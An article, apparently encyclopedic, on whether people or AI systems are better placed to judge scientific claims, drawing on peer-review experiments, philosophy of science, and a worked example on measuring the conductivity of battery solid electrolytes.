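# Are humans better placed than AI to check scientific claims?

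## What it means to check a scientific claim

Scientists test one another's claims before they rely on them. The best-known procedure is peer review, in which other specialists assess a paper before a journal or conference publishes it. Scientists also check claims in laboratories and seminars, and mathematicians can use computer programs that check a proof line by line. Until recently, people did almost all of the judging. In the 2020s, scientists began to use systems built on large language models (programs trained on enormous amounts of text), which can read a paper and write a criticism of it. Some scientists and philosophers argue that people should remain the judges of scientific claims. Others argue that people are worse at checking them and that AI already reviews papers better.

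Much of the disagreement depends on what checking includes. To check a claim is to test whether it is correct, well supported and important enough to rely on, and a claim can pass one of these tests but fail another. Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, separate comprehension (what the paper claims, and under which assumptions), verification (whether the proofs, data, code and citations support it) and valuation (whether it is useful, and to whom). A single score for a paper combines all three, even though a paper may be clear but wrong, or correct but of no interest to anyone.

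### How peer review works

When an author sends a manuscript to a journal, an editor decides whether it deserves a closer look and, if so, asks a few specialists, usually unpaid, to review it. In their reports, the specialists list errors, request further work and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. The author responds, often with new analyses, and the editor decides. Large computer science conferences follow much the same steps to a deadline. Software helps match thousands of submissions to reviewers, authors write a short rebuttal, a senior reviewer weighs the reports in a "meta-review", and the programme chairs make the final decision.

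*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) breaks a reviewer's reading into tasks. The reviewer has to identify the central claims, find the evidence for each, recover the assumptions (including unstated ones), test whether the evidence supports the claims, ask whether the methods suit the question, and keep track of limitations and contradictions. Reviewers also judge novelty and significance, but Ma notes that they can often form a first opinion on those from the abstract, a figure and their sense of the field. Checking validity takes more work because the author has turned a network of claims and evidence into prose, and every reader has to reconstruct that network.

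Many papers now need checking. Submissions to the main track of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, and Zong and Zhang put the number of reviewers at more than 20,000. AI has greatly reduced the work of writing a plausible paper, but according to Ma, it has not reduced the work of checking one to the same degree.

### One claim and the ways to check it

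Suppose a group reports a new solid through which lithium ions move easily, with a conductivity of 5 millisiemens per centimetre (mS/cm) at room temperature. Battery researchers want such solids to replace the liquid between the electrodes of a lithium-ion cell. The group presses the powder into a pellet, puts an electrode on each face and measures the resistance. Kalyk, Pescara and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Robust Ionic Conductivity Determination of Sulfide-Based Solid Electrolytes for Solid-State Batteries*, give the formula that turns this into a conductivity:

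σ = d / (R × A)

Here d is the thickness of the pellet, R its resistance and A the area of the electrode. A pellet 1 mm thick, with electrodes 8 mm across and a resistance of 40 ohms, has a conductivity of about 5 mS/cm.

Someone looking for errors in the paper needs the text, a few hours and knowledge of the field. They can redo the calculation. If the methods section gives 80 ohms, the headline figure is twice what it should be. They can also notice missing information. The resistance of these soft sulfide materials changes with the pressure on the pellet, so a result reported without the pressure is incomplete, and a measurement on only one pellet doesn't show how much results vary between pellets. Language models do well at this sort of work. In Stanford HAI's *AI’s Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026), the computer scientist James Zou describes AI as strongest on "objective,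 checkable inconsistencies and technical issues", such as a number in a table that does not match the text.

A checker can also try to reproduce the analysis. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis. Here the data are impedance spectra. The group applies a small alternating voltage at many frequencies, records the response, and fits to it an "equivalent circuit", an imaginary network of resistors and similar parts that would respond in the same way. The fit gives R. Kalyk and colleagues stress how much depends on the choice of circuit and the quality of the fit, and the fit also depends on how the software weights different parts of the data. Two honest analysts could therefore get somewhat different conductivities from the same file. The checker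 does not need a laboratory, but cannot start until the group hands over the raw spectra, the settings and the software.

Replication, in the National Academies' usage, means that a study collects its own data on the same question and gets a consistent answer. This requires a laboratory and some weeks. To make a closely related, well-known material, Kalyk and colleagues worked under argon throughout, ground the ingredients by hand, sealed them in carbon-coated quartz and heated them at 550 °C for two weeks. They then confirmed the purity, pressed the powder for 40 minutes, applied the electrodes and measured three pellets for each pressure.

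Even then the answer may be unclear. Ohno, Bernges, Buchheim and colleagues (2020), in *How Certain Are the Reported Ionic Conductivities of Thiophosphate-Based Solid Electrolytes?*, sent identical powders of five lithium conductors to eight groups and asked each to measure their conductivity with its usual procedure. For the best conductor, the results ranged from 1.3 to 5.8 mS/cm. No single factor (pressing, pellet density, cell dimensions) explained the spread across all the samples. The organisers had made all the material, so the spread came only from preparing the pellets, measuring and analysing. A second laboratory that found 2.5 mS/cm for the imaginary new solid would therefore not have refuted the claim of 5 mS/cm. Ohno and colleagues recommend measuring three samples and, for any new material above 1 mS/cm, sending some to another group.

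Some papers also contain a proof. Suppose a paper includes a theorem that, in its model of the crystal, ions can cross the whole solid once the share of empty sites passes a certain threshold. Checking the proof takes mathematical skill and patience, or formal verification, which means translating the argument into a form that a program such as Lean can check step by step. A correct proof establishes that the conclusion follows from the model, but whether the powder behaves like the model has to be tested in the laboratory. Laboratory results can also vary. The groups in the study by Ohno and colleagues gave estimates of the activation barrier, the energy an ion needs to hop from one site to the next, that differed by up to 128 millielectronvolts for the same sample. A theorist's calculated barrier could therefore agree with one laboratory's estimate and conflict with another's. Ohno and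 colleagues advise against treating such agreement alone as validation of either the theory or the experiment.

Part of checking a scientific claim is judging whether the result matters. Ohno and colleagues treat a conductivity above 1 mS/cm as enough to make a material viable for solid-state batteries, while Kalyk and colleagues describe researchers looking for solids above 10 mS/cm that are also stable against the electrodes. A solid at 5 mS/cm might be an advance, or it might matter little if it reacts with lithium metal or needs an expensive element. Ma calls novelty and significance partly social judgments, because they depend on what people in the field already know and care about. The checker therefore needs to know the field and, for a battery material, have some view of what people want from batteries.

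The last step is the decision to accept. A journal gives its editor the authority to make that decision, though the editor may never have seen a pellet of the material. Acceptance also tends to come before much of the checking described above. Zong and Zhang propose a ladder of eight levels, which starts with noting that a paper is relevant to a topic and rises through checks of single claims, technical audits, running the supplied code, reproduction and replication to successful use by others. An ordinary referee's report on the new conductor would probably stop at the technical audit. A battery company deciding whether to build a cell with the solid has more money at stake and would want checks from higher levels.

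### Being right and being entitled to decide

In the example, the people who made the sample know it best and are probably more likely than any referee to be right about its conductivity, but no journal lets them accept their own paper. They have an epistemic advantage, meaning a greater likelihood of judging a claim correctly, but not an institutional one. An institutional advantage means being better suited to hold the authority to accept or reject claims, for example because others can question and sanction the person who decides. An editor outside the specialism may have only the institutional advantage, and consults referees to make up for knowing less about the subject.

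Arguments about AI easily shift between who checks claims more accurately and who should be responsible for accepting them. Zong and Zhang address responsibility when they write that accountable people would remain necessary even if AI became a much stronger verifier, since people and institutions must take responsibility for what enters the shared record. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* makes a related argument that AI agents cannot be trustworthy members of a scientific community because they lack moral agency. Neither argument depends on people being more accurate than machines. But accuracy is still part of what makes anyone suited to decide, and an editor who kept accepting false claims would soon lose the post despite being accountable for them.

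Judges decide whether a claim is accepted, while stewards look after the standards, priorities and uses of science over time. Ohno and colleagues acted as stewards, not judges, when they proposed that papers on ion conductors should report measurements in triplicate. A referee who applies that rule to a manuscript helps the judge and does not need to have had any part in setting the rule.

Someone can want people to be the stewards of science without minding much whether they judge the evidence. Binz, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice*, collected the views of four groups of researchers. One group, Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman, concede that AI may come to do some scientific work better than people. They would still reserve two parts of stewardship for people, however capable the systems become: choosing the direction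 of science, and understanding nature as the aim of basic research, so that a successful prediction nobody can explain would fall short of that aim. Eric Schulz and colleagues, another group, think the restriction unnecessary. They ask why we should refuse an AI system's choice of topics if it had a record of picking fruitful ones and kept within ethical and legal guidelines. Branas and Levine (2026), in *AI and authorship*, go further than Botvinick and Gershman. They want both the original research question and the final judgment of the evidence to stay "human-led".

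### Which people, and which AI

Whether people are better placed also depends on who is being compared. The comparison might be between one person and one model, a community of researchers and a collection of models, or people working alone and people working with AI. The answer can differ between these comparisons even when the facts are the same.

Suppose a referee misses a certain flaw half the time and a model misses it 40 per cent of the time. The model is the better individual checker. But if three referees make independent mistakes and the editor acts when any of them spots the flaw, all three miss it only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 per cent of the time. Three runs of one model that always fails on the same cases still miss it 40 per cent of the time. Errors that several checkers tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors, and they can cancel the advantage of a better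 individual checker. Real panels fall between these extremes, because referees trained in the same school share blind spots and different models do not fail on exactly the same cases.

When a referee uses the model, the chance that both miss the flaw depends on how they work together. If the referee reads the paper before consulting the model, and their misses are independent, both miss the flaw 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 per cent of the time. If the referee relies only on the model's report, both miss it 40 per cent of the time, the same as the model alone. The tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny is called automation bias.

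The comparison also depends on the time and tools each side has. A specialist with a free week can check a paper more thoroughly than a tired referee with an afternoon. Similarly, a model that sees only a paper's text is weaker than a system like *FactReview* (2026), which compares claims with the literature, examines derivations and runs the paper's code. FactReview's developers intend it to support reviewers, not replace them.

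### How much checking AI already does

Review panels made up only of humans are becoming hard to find, at least at computer science conferences. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21 per cent of the reviews at a major AI conference. According to *Fighting Fire with Fire*, some reviewers and editors use AI tools without declaring it, which journals find hard to detect, and when several reviewers of one paper privately consult similar models, their reviews are no longer independent, as the journal assumes they are. Some conferences have tried to police AI use. According to *AI's latest casualty*, the International Conference on Machine Learning rejected about 500 submissions in March 2026 after it caught roughly as many reviewers, linked to those submissions, breaking a rule against using AI.

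Others have brought AI in openly. The AAAI-26 conference had an AI reviewer write on every main-track submission, and Zou and collaborators ran a randomized experiment that gave human reviewers AI feedback on roughly 20,000 reviews. *Pandora's Box* reports that at Agents4Science, a conference for research led by AI, three language models scored 315 papers, the organisers asked people to review the 80 that passed a threshold, and 48 were accepted. In *How do authors want to use AI for review?*, Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi (2026) surveyed researchers who had received both AI and human reviews of their work. The researchers overwhelmingly preferred using AI as a private check before submission to using it in place of referees.

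*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys these developments up to June 2026, including tools that write reviews, match reviewers to papers, draft meta-reviews and help authors reply. Kong, Sun and colleagues find AI reliable as an assistant on structured tasks whose results can be checked by something outside the model, but unreliable on tasks that require scientific judgment. In nearly all of these arrangements, a person still decides whether to accept a paper.

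### Grounds and complaints

Those who want people to remain the judges of scientific claims give four reasons. The first is diversity, since people who differ in training and outlook make different mistakes and pursue different ideas, whereas Branas and Levine fear that researchers who rely on similar AI systems will converge. The second is embodied experience. Working with instruments and materials gives people tacit knowledge, which is skill gained by practice that they cannot fully put into words, and King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, still ranks people ahead of AI on this. The third is accountability, because a human reviewer has to explain a judgment and bear the consequences if it was careless or dishonest. Times Higher Education's *AI is not a peer, so it can’t do peer review* asks who would answer for a bot's judgment. The fourth is social situatedness, meaning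 that people belong to the communities that do science and to the societies that live with its results, and so have a stake in what science accepts. The first two reasons mainly support an epistemic advantage, and the other two an institutional one.

Critics say human judges are slow, biased and limited in memory. Zou describes overburdened reviewers who cannot keep up as submissions grow. Schulz and colleagues observe that people are prone to some of the flaws critics find in language models, including discrimination. No referee can remember more than a small part of the literature, while King says AI systems can search and process more information than any person could.

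## The case for people as judges and stewards of science

Most defenders of human judges accept these complaints. Akhil Bhardwaj, the management scholar who wrote the Times Higher Education essay against AI reviewers, calls peer review "imperfect, sometimes exclusionary, occasionally petty". Botvinick and Gershman, in the debate that Binz and colleagues organised, begin by describing literatures too large to absorb and an overtaxed review system. They want people in charge anyway, so their case can't rest on people being fast or fair. Put together from its various holders, the argument runs like this:

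1. To accept a scientific claim, someone has to decide how much evidence is enough, whether the result matters and what counts as an explanation. Finding errors is only part of the work.
2. A scientific community makes these decisions well when its members work independently, start from different places, criticise one another and can change one another's minds.
3. Whoever decides must be able to answer for the decision, to other scientists and to the public.
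4. People belong to such communities and can answer for what they decide. AI systems don't and can't, however good their reviews.
5. So people should make the final judgment on scientific claims and look after the direction and standards of science, with AI as an aid.

Nobody states this argument in quite this form. Much of the first premise comes from Botvinick and Gershman, who call the choice of what to study and which explanations count "irreducibly human". Most of the second comes from Branas and Levine, who describe science as an evolutionary system in which many independent and often wasteful efforts compete and evidence selects among them. The third appears in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, which gives scientists who use such agents a duty to address questions from other scientists and the public. Bhardwaj argues for the fourth.

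Branas and Levine still leave AI a large role, under a principle they call "augmentation without abdication". They would let it validate data, debug code and test whether an analysis reproduces. Only people would assess data quality, list all of a study's limitations and make the final judgment of the evidence. In their view, a person who merely approves the output of a process run by machines does not control it. But both sets of tasks involve checking, and they are hard to separate. For example, a program that flags a faulty impedance spectrum while validating data has already assessed the quality of that data.

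### Decisions that depend on values

In *Responsible AI for Research*, Mussgnug, Leonelli and Vallor trace part of the first premise to the philosopher Richard Rudner, who argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgments whenever they accept a hypothesis. Scientists are rarely certain, so they have to decide how much evidence to demand, and that should depend on the consequences of being wrong. A group deciding whether to make a second pellet of a new lithium conductor can act on one measurement, but a carmaker about to put the material in passenger cars needs more. Reporting a probability doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to decide when the evidence is good enough to state it. The philosopher Helen Longino adds that even purely scientific virtues conflict. A simpler theory may fit the data less closely, and the data do not determine how much fit to give up for simplicity.

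Botvinick and Gershman apply the same idea to how scientists choose problems. Scientists' sense of what is interesting, timely or permissible changes with the culture around them. Psychiatrists no longer treat homosexuality as a disease, geneticists have abandoned eugenics, and animal experiments face growing restrictions. An AI system might advise on such matters, and its developers might align it with the values people hold now. But Botvinick and Gershman think that is very different from letting the system govern how those values change. They call this boundary the "subjective limit". They think people have a point of view, made up of knowledge and values meaningful to them, that nobody can automate.

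These arguments support people as stewards of science better than as judges. Suppose battery researchers agree that a claim of high conductivity needs three pellets, a stated pressure and a test against lithium metal. They have used their values to set the standard, and an AI system could then apply it to every manuscript, perhaps more consistently than they would. To argue that people should also be the judges, a defender has to show that applying the standard requires new value judgments in case after case. That is plausible when a paper is strong on one virtue and weak on another, but much less so when it gives the same resistance as 80 ohms in one place and 40 in another.

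### How a community finds errors

The second premise is older than the debate about AI. In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described four norms of science. One of them, organized skepticism, requires scientists to suspend judgment on a claim until they have examined it by empirical and logical criteria, however revered the claim or its author. Merton saw this as a practice of the institution. An individual scientist may be gullible or attached to a theory, but rivals will check the result, and they have a motive to find problems the author would rather not find. The author expects this and takes more care beforehand. Merton attributed the rarity of fraud in science to this policing rather than to any special honesty among scientists.

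*The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, an editor-in-chief's view of the field, warns that replacing referees with AI would endanger collegiality and trust, which it counts among Merton's pillars of scientific ethics. Merton's four norms include neither by name. They do include universalism, the rule that scientists should judge a claim by impersonal criteria regardless of its source, under which an objection from a language model counts as much as the same objection from a professor.

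Longino wants critics for a different reason. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she argues that data support a hypothesis only together with background assumptions, and that people seldom notice an assumption everyone around them shares. In one of her examples, anthropologists studying human evolution assumed that men's hunting drove the development of tools, and they took chipped stones as evidence of hunting. Others began from women's gathering and saw the same stones as tools for preparing plants. It took people who didn't share the first group's assumption to point it out, since that group had made no obvious mistake for a referee to catch.

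Criticism therefore makes a community more objective, but only under certain conditions. Longino gives four, which she refined in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002):

- The community needs recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences, and has to value criticism there almost as highly as new research. Otherwise, someone who finds an error has nowhere to report it and little reason to look.
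- Members have to take criticism up, so that what the community believes changes over time. An error that everyone has heard about and nobody corrects goes on misleading people.
- Critics and authors need public standards to which both can appeal. Then they can work out whether an objection succeeds, and they can also criticise the standards.
- Rank and money must not settle disputes. Longino asks for a "tempered equality" of intellectual authority, in which expertise counts but everyone able to contribute gets a hearing. Outsiders are the people most likely to doubt what insiders take for granted.

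Standpoint theory also predicts which outsiders will be most useful. The philosopher Sandra Harding, in *Whose Science? Whose Knowledge?* (1991), argues that social position affects what people notice, and that people in dominant positions have the least reason to question assumptions that suit them. Research that starts from the lives of less powerful people should therefore turn up errors that others miss. For example, much of what psychiatrists believed about gay men came from studies of patients and prisoners. A gay former student of the psychologist Evelyn Hooker saw that this sampling left out men like himself and his friends, and urged her to study them. In 1957 she reported that experts who read the psychological test results of 30 gay and 30 heterosexual men could not tell the groups apart.

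Harding did not think that social position produces insight automatically, or that only members of a group can start from its experience. If a male historian can learn to ask questions that begin from women's lives, a model trained on millions of accounts of those lives might learn to do so too. Marco Marelli and colleagues, who also took part in the debate that Binz and colleagues organised, give a reason for doubt. The language models they discuss mostly reflect Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations, and prompts do not easily make them represent anyone else. But this is a limitation of particular models, and developers could change it.

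### Which grounds would survive better AI

*In the room but not on the byline*, by an addiction researcher and journal editor, argues that AI cannot, "at least for now", weigh competing values, place findings in the context of people's lives, or bear moral and professional accountability. The hedge suits the first two limits better than the last. Weighing values and understanding a patient's situation depend partly on how capable AI is, which may improve, but accountability depends on what people are prepared to do with a system that has made a mistake.

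*Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* gives conditions for being responsible for an outcome, including control over it, a duty concerning it, and the capacity to bear moral or legal responsibility. Accuracy is not among them, so making a model more accurate would not bring it closer to meeting the conditions. Botvinick and Gershman add that accountable agents ultimately control their own actions and voluntarily submit to a system that regulates them. Treating an AI system as accountable in this sense would mean recognising it as a person, which they think would be a mistake. This argument gives people only an institutional advantage, which would disappear if law and custom changed. Many enthusiasts for AI in science accept the argument. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026), which argues for developing AI scientists, still leaves it to people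 to "take responsibility".

Diversity gives people an epistemic advantage that would remain even if any single model improved, because copies of a model share its errors. A sufficiently varied set of models might remove that advantage. Branas and Levine reply that "simulated diversity within a machine system" cannot replace competing human approaches. They state this as a principle, but researchers can measure how far the errors of different systems overlap. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri said on a panel published as Data & Society's *The Craft of Science with AI* (2026) that in 2024 she and the psychologist Molly Crockett had predicted scientific monocultures, and that evidence for some of their predictions had since appeared.

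Embodied experience is also an epistemic ground, and the one that rests most plainly on present limits, since robots already do some laboratory work.

Social situatedness supports both an epistemic and an institutional advantage. Harding claims that members of a society notice errors because of where they stand in it, an epistemic advantage that better models might reduce. People also live with the results of science. *Rejoinder* (2026), part of a discussion of an experiment on authors' rankings of their own conference papers, bases human accountability for the final judgment on the fact that human communities read, interpret and build on scientific work. Better AI would not change who those readers are, so this institutional advantage would survive.

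But the argument from social situatedness may justify more than scientists want. If living with the results entitles people to a say, then patients and battery users are entitled to one too, and journals rarely ask them. Journals choose an electrochemist to referee a paper on lithium conductors for her expertise, and she has no greater stake in safe batteries than anyone else who drives an electric car. Social situatedness is a reason to keep decisions about science with people, but it gives no special support to the small group who make them now.

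### Real communities and machine critics

Longino's conditions describe how a scientific community ought to work, and peer review often falls well short of them. Journals usually keep referees' reports confidential, so readers of a published paper usually can't see what the critics said. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, cite earlier research that found human reviewers to be biased by who the author is, which violates equality of authority, and resistant to heterodox findings, which weakens the uptake of criticism. They also cite low agreement between reviewers of the same paper. This is harder to interpret, because referees may disagree either because they start from different assumptions, as Longino would hope, or because they have no common standards.

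Bhardwaj proposes investing in human reviewing, with better training and more recognition for reviewers. That may work, but until it does, the fair comparison for AI reviewers is with the referees journals have now, and AI reviewers already meet some of Longino's conditions. One proposal from King and Worthington, described in Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*, would let some journals stop using human reviews routinely. Authors would submit a paper with an AI review, written to the journal's official prompt, and their reply to that review. The editor would use all three to judge the paper. If the journal published the prompt, authors would know the standards in advance, as few do when the referee is anonymous.

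Bhardwaj asks what it would mean to persuade a bot. An author can answer a model's objection and the model can withdraw it, but it will treat the next author as if nothing had happened unless someone gives it a lasting memory or retrains it. A referee who learns from an author that a measurement technique works will remember it when reviewing the next manuscript and may tell colleagues. Criticism can therefore change a human community without anyone arranging it. This is an advantage for people, but engineers could probably remove much of it.

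Bhardwaj also doubts that authors would put as much effort into persuading a machine as into persuading a person. Some evidence suggests that they take a machine's criticism seriously. Schulz and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which researchers received reviews of their own papers from GPT-4, a language model well behind today's. The feedback was helpful or very helpful according to 57.4 per cent of the researchers, and 82.4 per cent thought it more useful than feedback from at least some human reviewers. However, the reviews were only private advice, so the study provides little evidence of how authors would behave if a machine could reject their papers.

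Trust in science also doesn't always depend on knowing the person behind a result. Nicole Nelson, who studies scientific methods and took part in the Data & Society panel, borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. Grain buyers once relied on a seller they knew, and later on standard weights. Scientists who train models on data from many laboratories cannot know everyone who produced it, so they look for signs of quality in the data. Impersonal standards have replaced personal trust in science before, and where they work, it matters less that a reviewer belongs to no community.

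AI reviewers have the most trouble with equality of authority. Only a few companies and prestigious universities have the computing power to develop the largest models, as Mussgnug and colleagues point out, and governments and communities elsewhere have little control over how those models work. King, despite the results of his own study, asks whether OpenAI and Anthropic should be deciding what good science is. Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, describes a related fear among critics of AI review. A prompt contains someone's idea of a good paper, and if many journals adopt it, the views that dominate a discipline today could stay dominant permanently. Editors and referees also favour orthodox views, but they retire, and their successors may think differently. A prompt could remain in use long after they retire, although a journal could revise it at any time.

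### Collaborator or tool

Schulz and colleagues, writing in the debate that Binz and colleagues organised, object to the sharp line the fourth premise draws between people and AI. They compare working with a language model to working with a research assistant or doctoral student. Both can do excellent work and make mistakes, and a careful scientist checks what either produces. People also plagiarise and fabricate, and science already has rules for that, so they see no need for new ones. In keeping with this view, they had GPT-4 write the first draft of their contribution from meeting notes.

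The other groups mostly reject the comparison. Marelli and colleagues point out that a supervisor can ask a student for reasons, expect the student to learn from a mistake, and judge the student's values and motives. Emily Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West argue that people, unlike tools, take responsibility for their mistakes. They regard papers as messages between scientists who are trying to understand the world together, and they think a scientist who has a model write a review gives up a duty to colleagues. They also predicted that language models would be less effective than specialised tools for most scientific tasks. That prediction has held up poorly. In the study by King and Worthington, former journal editors preferred the AI review to a well-paid expert's in 87 per cent of the comparisons they judged. The argument about duty does not depend on the prediction, since scientists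 can owe their colleagues a careful reading even if a machine would read more carefully.

Schulz and colleagues accept that the comparison with a doctoral student also has a limit. No journal lets a doctoral student decide alone what to publish, and they say responsibility for research remains with its human authors. But students become professors and editors once they have a good enough record, and Schulz and colleagues would similarly let an AI system with a good record choose research topics.

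Botvinick and Gershman would not let an AI choose research topics, however good its record. An AI scientist may tell us about a better way to fold proteins, they write, but we should not want one that tells us it would rather study something else. Their distinction between following human values and governing how those values change supports this position. People decide what counts as a fruitful topic, and a system that chose topics for long enough would influence what scientists found interesting. It would therefore help set the standard by which they judged its record, so a good record would be weaker evidence of its reliability than it would be for a system that measures conductivity. However, professors who choose topics for decades influence their fields in the same way, and universities accept this when they give them tenure.

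This objection is much weaker when the task is to check one paper. Researchers can compare a system's verdicts on conductivity with careful measurements it had no part in choosing, and if it does well, they have good reason to rely on it to find errors. In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) accepts, on what he calls limited evidence, that AI can do a referee's job of improving papers. He still wants an accountable editor to decide what to publish, advised by human reviewers the editor trusts.

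## The case that people are the weaker checkers

Critics of human reviewers start with the shortage of them. In *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (2026), Turner describes a journal that turned down one of his own papers without review because it was getting more submissions than it could handle. He had reviewed 13 manuscripts for *PLOS Computational Biology* alone in six months, and was declining more requests than ever. Critics add that the reviews editors do get are inconsistent and biased, and that reviewers overlook most of the errors in a paper.

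### Too many papers

Reviewing a paper properly takes hours that a specialist would otherwise spend on research or teaching, and the total grows with every submission. NeurIPS received 9,122 papers in 2021 and 30,709 in 2026, according to Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*. If three reviewers spent two hours each on every paper, as they assume, reviewing for the 2026 conference took about 184,000 hours, or 92 years of one researcher's work. Three-quarters of that time went to rejected papers. ICLR, another large machine learning conference, looks set to receive more than 60,000 submissions for 2027.

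Submissions have also risen at arXiv, the server where scientists post papers before peer review. It received 20,569 papers in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24 (*Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*), and now limits each user to two a month. AI accounts for some of the growth. TecnoAndroid's *Peer review e intelligenza artificiale* cites an analysis in *Science* of more than two million preprints, in which authors who seemed to use AI increased their output by 23.7 to 89.3 per cent, depending on the field. The same article mentions a biomedical researcher in Namur who gets up to 20 invitations to review in a day and declines as many as 90 per cent of them.

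Authors wait a long time as a result. NeurIPS authors who submitted on 28 May 2021 saw their first reviews on 3 August and a decision on 28 September. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites a median of 100 to 160 days from submission to publication at leading journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. That figure dates from 2016 and includes the time authors spend on revisions, so it overstates how long reviewing takes. Still, no panel of people could match the AI reviewer at AAAI-26, which covered all 22,977 papers in full review.

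Some of the shortage comes from the way scientists organise reviewing. Moreno (2026), a journal editor, writes in *Peer Review at Capacity* that the problem is more than a lack of potential reviewers, because editors keep returning to the same few dependable colleagues, who get little recognition for the work. According to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), the International Conference on Machine Learning had 76,159 authors and 17,886 reviewers in 2026. Many of those authors are probably students who could not yet review well, but the conference used only a small part of its authors' expertise.

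Arbuzov and colleagues propose that each submission name one author as a reader. The readers would rank short summaries in batches of ten, and only the best 300 papers in every thousand would get full reviews. In a simulation, this took a little over half of today's reviewing hours and accepted 95.5 per cent of the papers ranked between the top 3 and the top 10 per cent, compared with 74 per cent now. The scheme works about as well without its optional AI filter at the start. However, the simulation assumes that a reader's ranking of a summary is as informative as a full review today, which nobody has measured. Authors whose papers were rejected at the first stage would also get no written review. The proposal suggests that the present delays could be partly avoided with people still as the judges, although an AI reviewer would be much faster.

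### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS has twice measured how much a paper's acceptance depends on who reviews it. In 2014 the programme chairs had two independent committees judge about a tenth of the submissions. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment without telling the reviewers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the 2014 results, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2021 results.

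| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other did not accept | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| The same share if both had chosen at random | 75% | 77.3% |

A different committee would therefore have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The committees did better than chance, but not by a wide margin. In 2021 they disagreed on 23 per cent of papers, compared with the 35.1 per cent expected had they chosen at random. The figure falls to 16 per cent if borderline decisions, which the senior reviewer had marked as open to change, count as agreement. But 24 papers got a unanimous yes from one committee and a unanimous no from the other. The committees agreed least about which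 papers were best. One chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, with only three in common.

Journals do no better. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. On average, about 34 per cent of the variation in reviewers' ratings reflected something on which reviewers of the same manuscript agreed. For decisions such as accept or reject, they used Cohen's kappa:

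κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means reviewers agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance. The average kappa was 0.17. If two reviewers each recommend half of all papers, they would agree on 50 per cent by chance, and on 58.5 per cent with a kappa of 0.17. The larger studies found less agreement than the small ones, so the true average may be lower still.

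Choosing reviewers more carefully might not help much. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analyzed 134,991 reviews of grant applications at four Norwegian funders. They examined factors including reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, and found mostly small effects on disagreement.

To explain why reviewers disagree, Cortes and Lawrence treat each score as the sum of a quality that all reviewers see in the paper, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. Once they remove leniency, the shared quality and the private opinion contribute almost equally to the variation in scores (1.28 and 1.27 in their units). Some of that private opinion is judgment about novelty and interest, so a high rate of disagreement does not by itself show that reviewers get facts wrong.

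Cortes and Lawrence also looked up how often the papers had been cited seven years later. Among the accepted papers, reviewers' scores had almost no relation to citations (a correlation of 0.05). This is partly because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which leaves less to compare. Citations are also a rough measure of worth. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores collected more citations. They conclude that the 2014 reviewers were good at recognising weak papers and poor at recognising strong ones.

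This kind of inconsistency is less damaging than it looks. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that both chose papers by counting references would agree perfectly and choose badly. When judges make mistakes, variation among them can prevent them from all rejecting the same kind of paper. Averaging over more reviewers also reduces random error. In the simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, raising the number of reviews from three to eight increased the chance of accepting a paper ranked between the top 3 and the top 10 per cent from 74 to 90 per cent, but took nearly three times as many hours.

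### Famous names and favoured theories

Averaging does not remove a bias that reviewers share. Jürgen Huber and colleagues tested for one in *Nobel and novice* (2022) by sending reviewers the same finance manuscript with different names on it. Vernon Smith, who has a Nobel prize in economics, had written it with a little-known younger co-author. When it carried only Smith's name, 23 per cent of reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 48 per cent when it carried no name and 65 per cent when it carried only the younger author's name.

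An older experiment gave a more dramatic result that is harder to interpret. In 1982 the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took 12 articles by authors from prestigious departments and resubmitted them, under invented names and institutions, to the journals that had published them. Three journals noticed the resubmission. Eight of the other nine rejected the article, often for serious flaws in its methods. Peters and Ceci suspected prejudice against unknown institutions, but the NeurIPS experiments suggest that a second set of reviewers would reject about half of accepted papers even with nothing changed. The experiment by Huber and colleagues is better evidence of bias because it directly compares reactions to different names.

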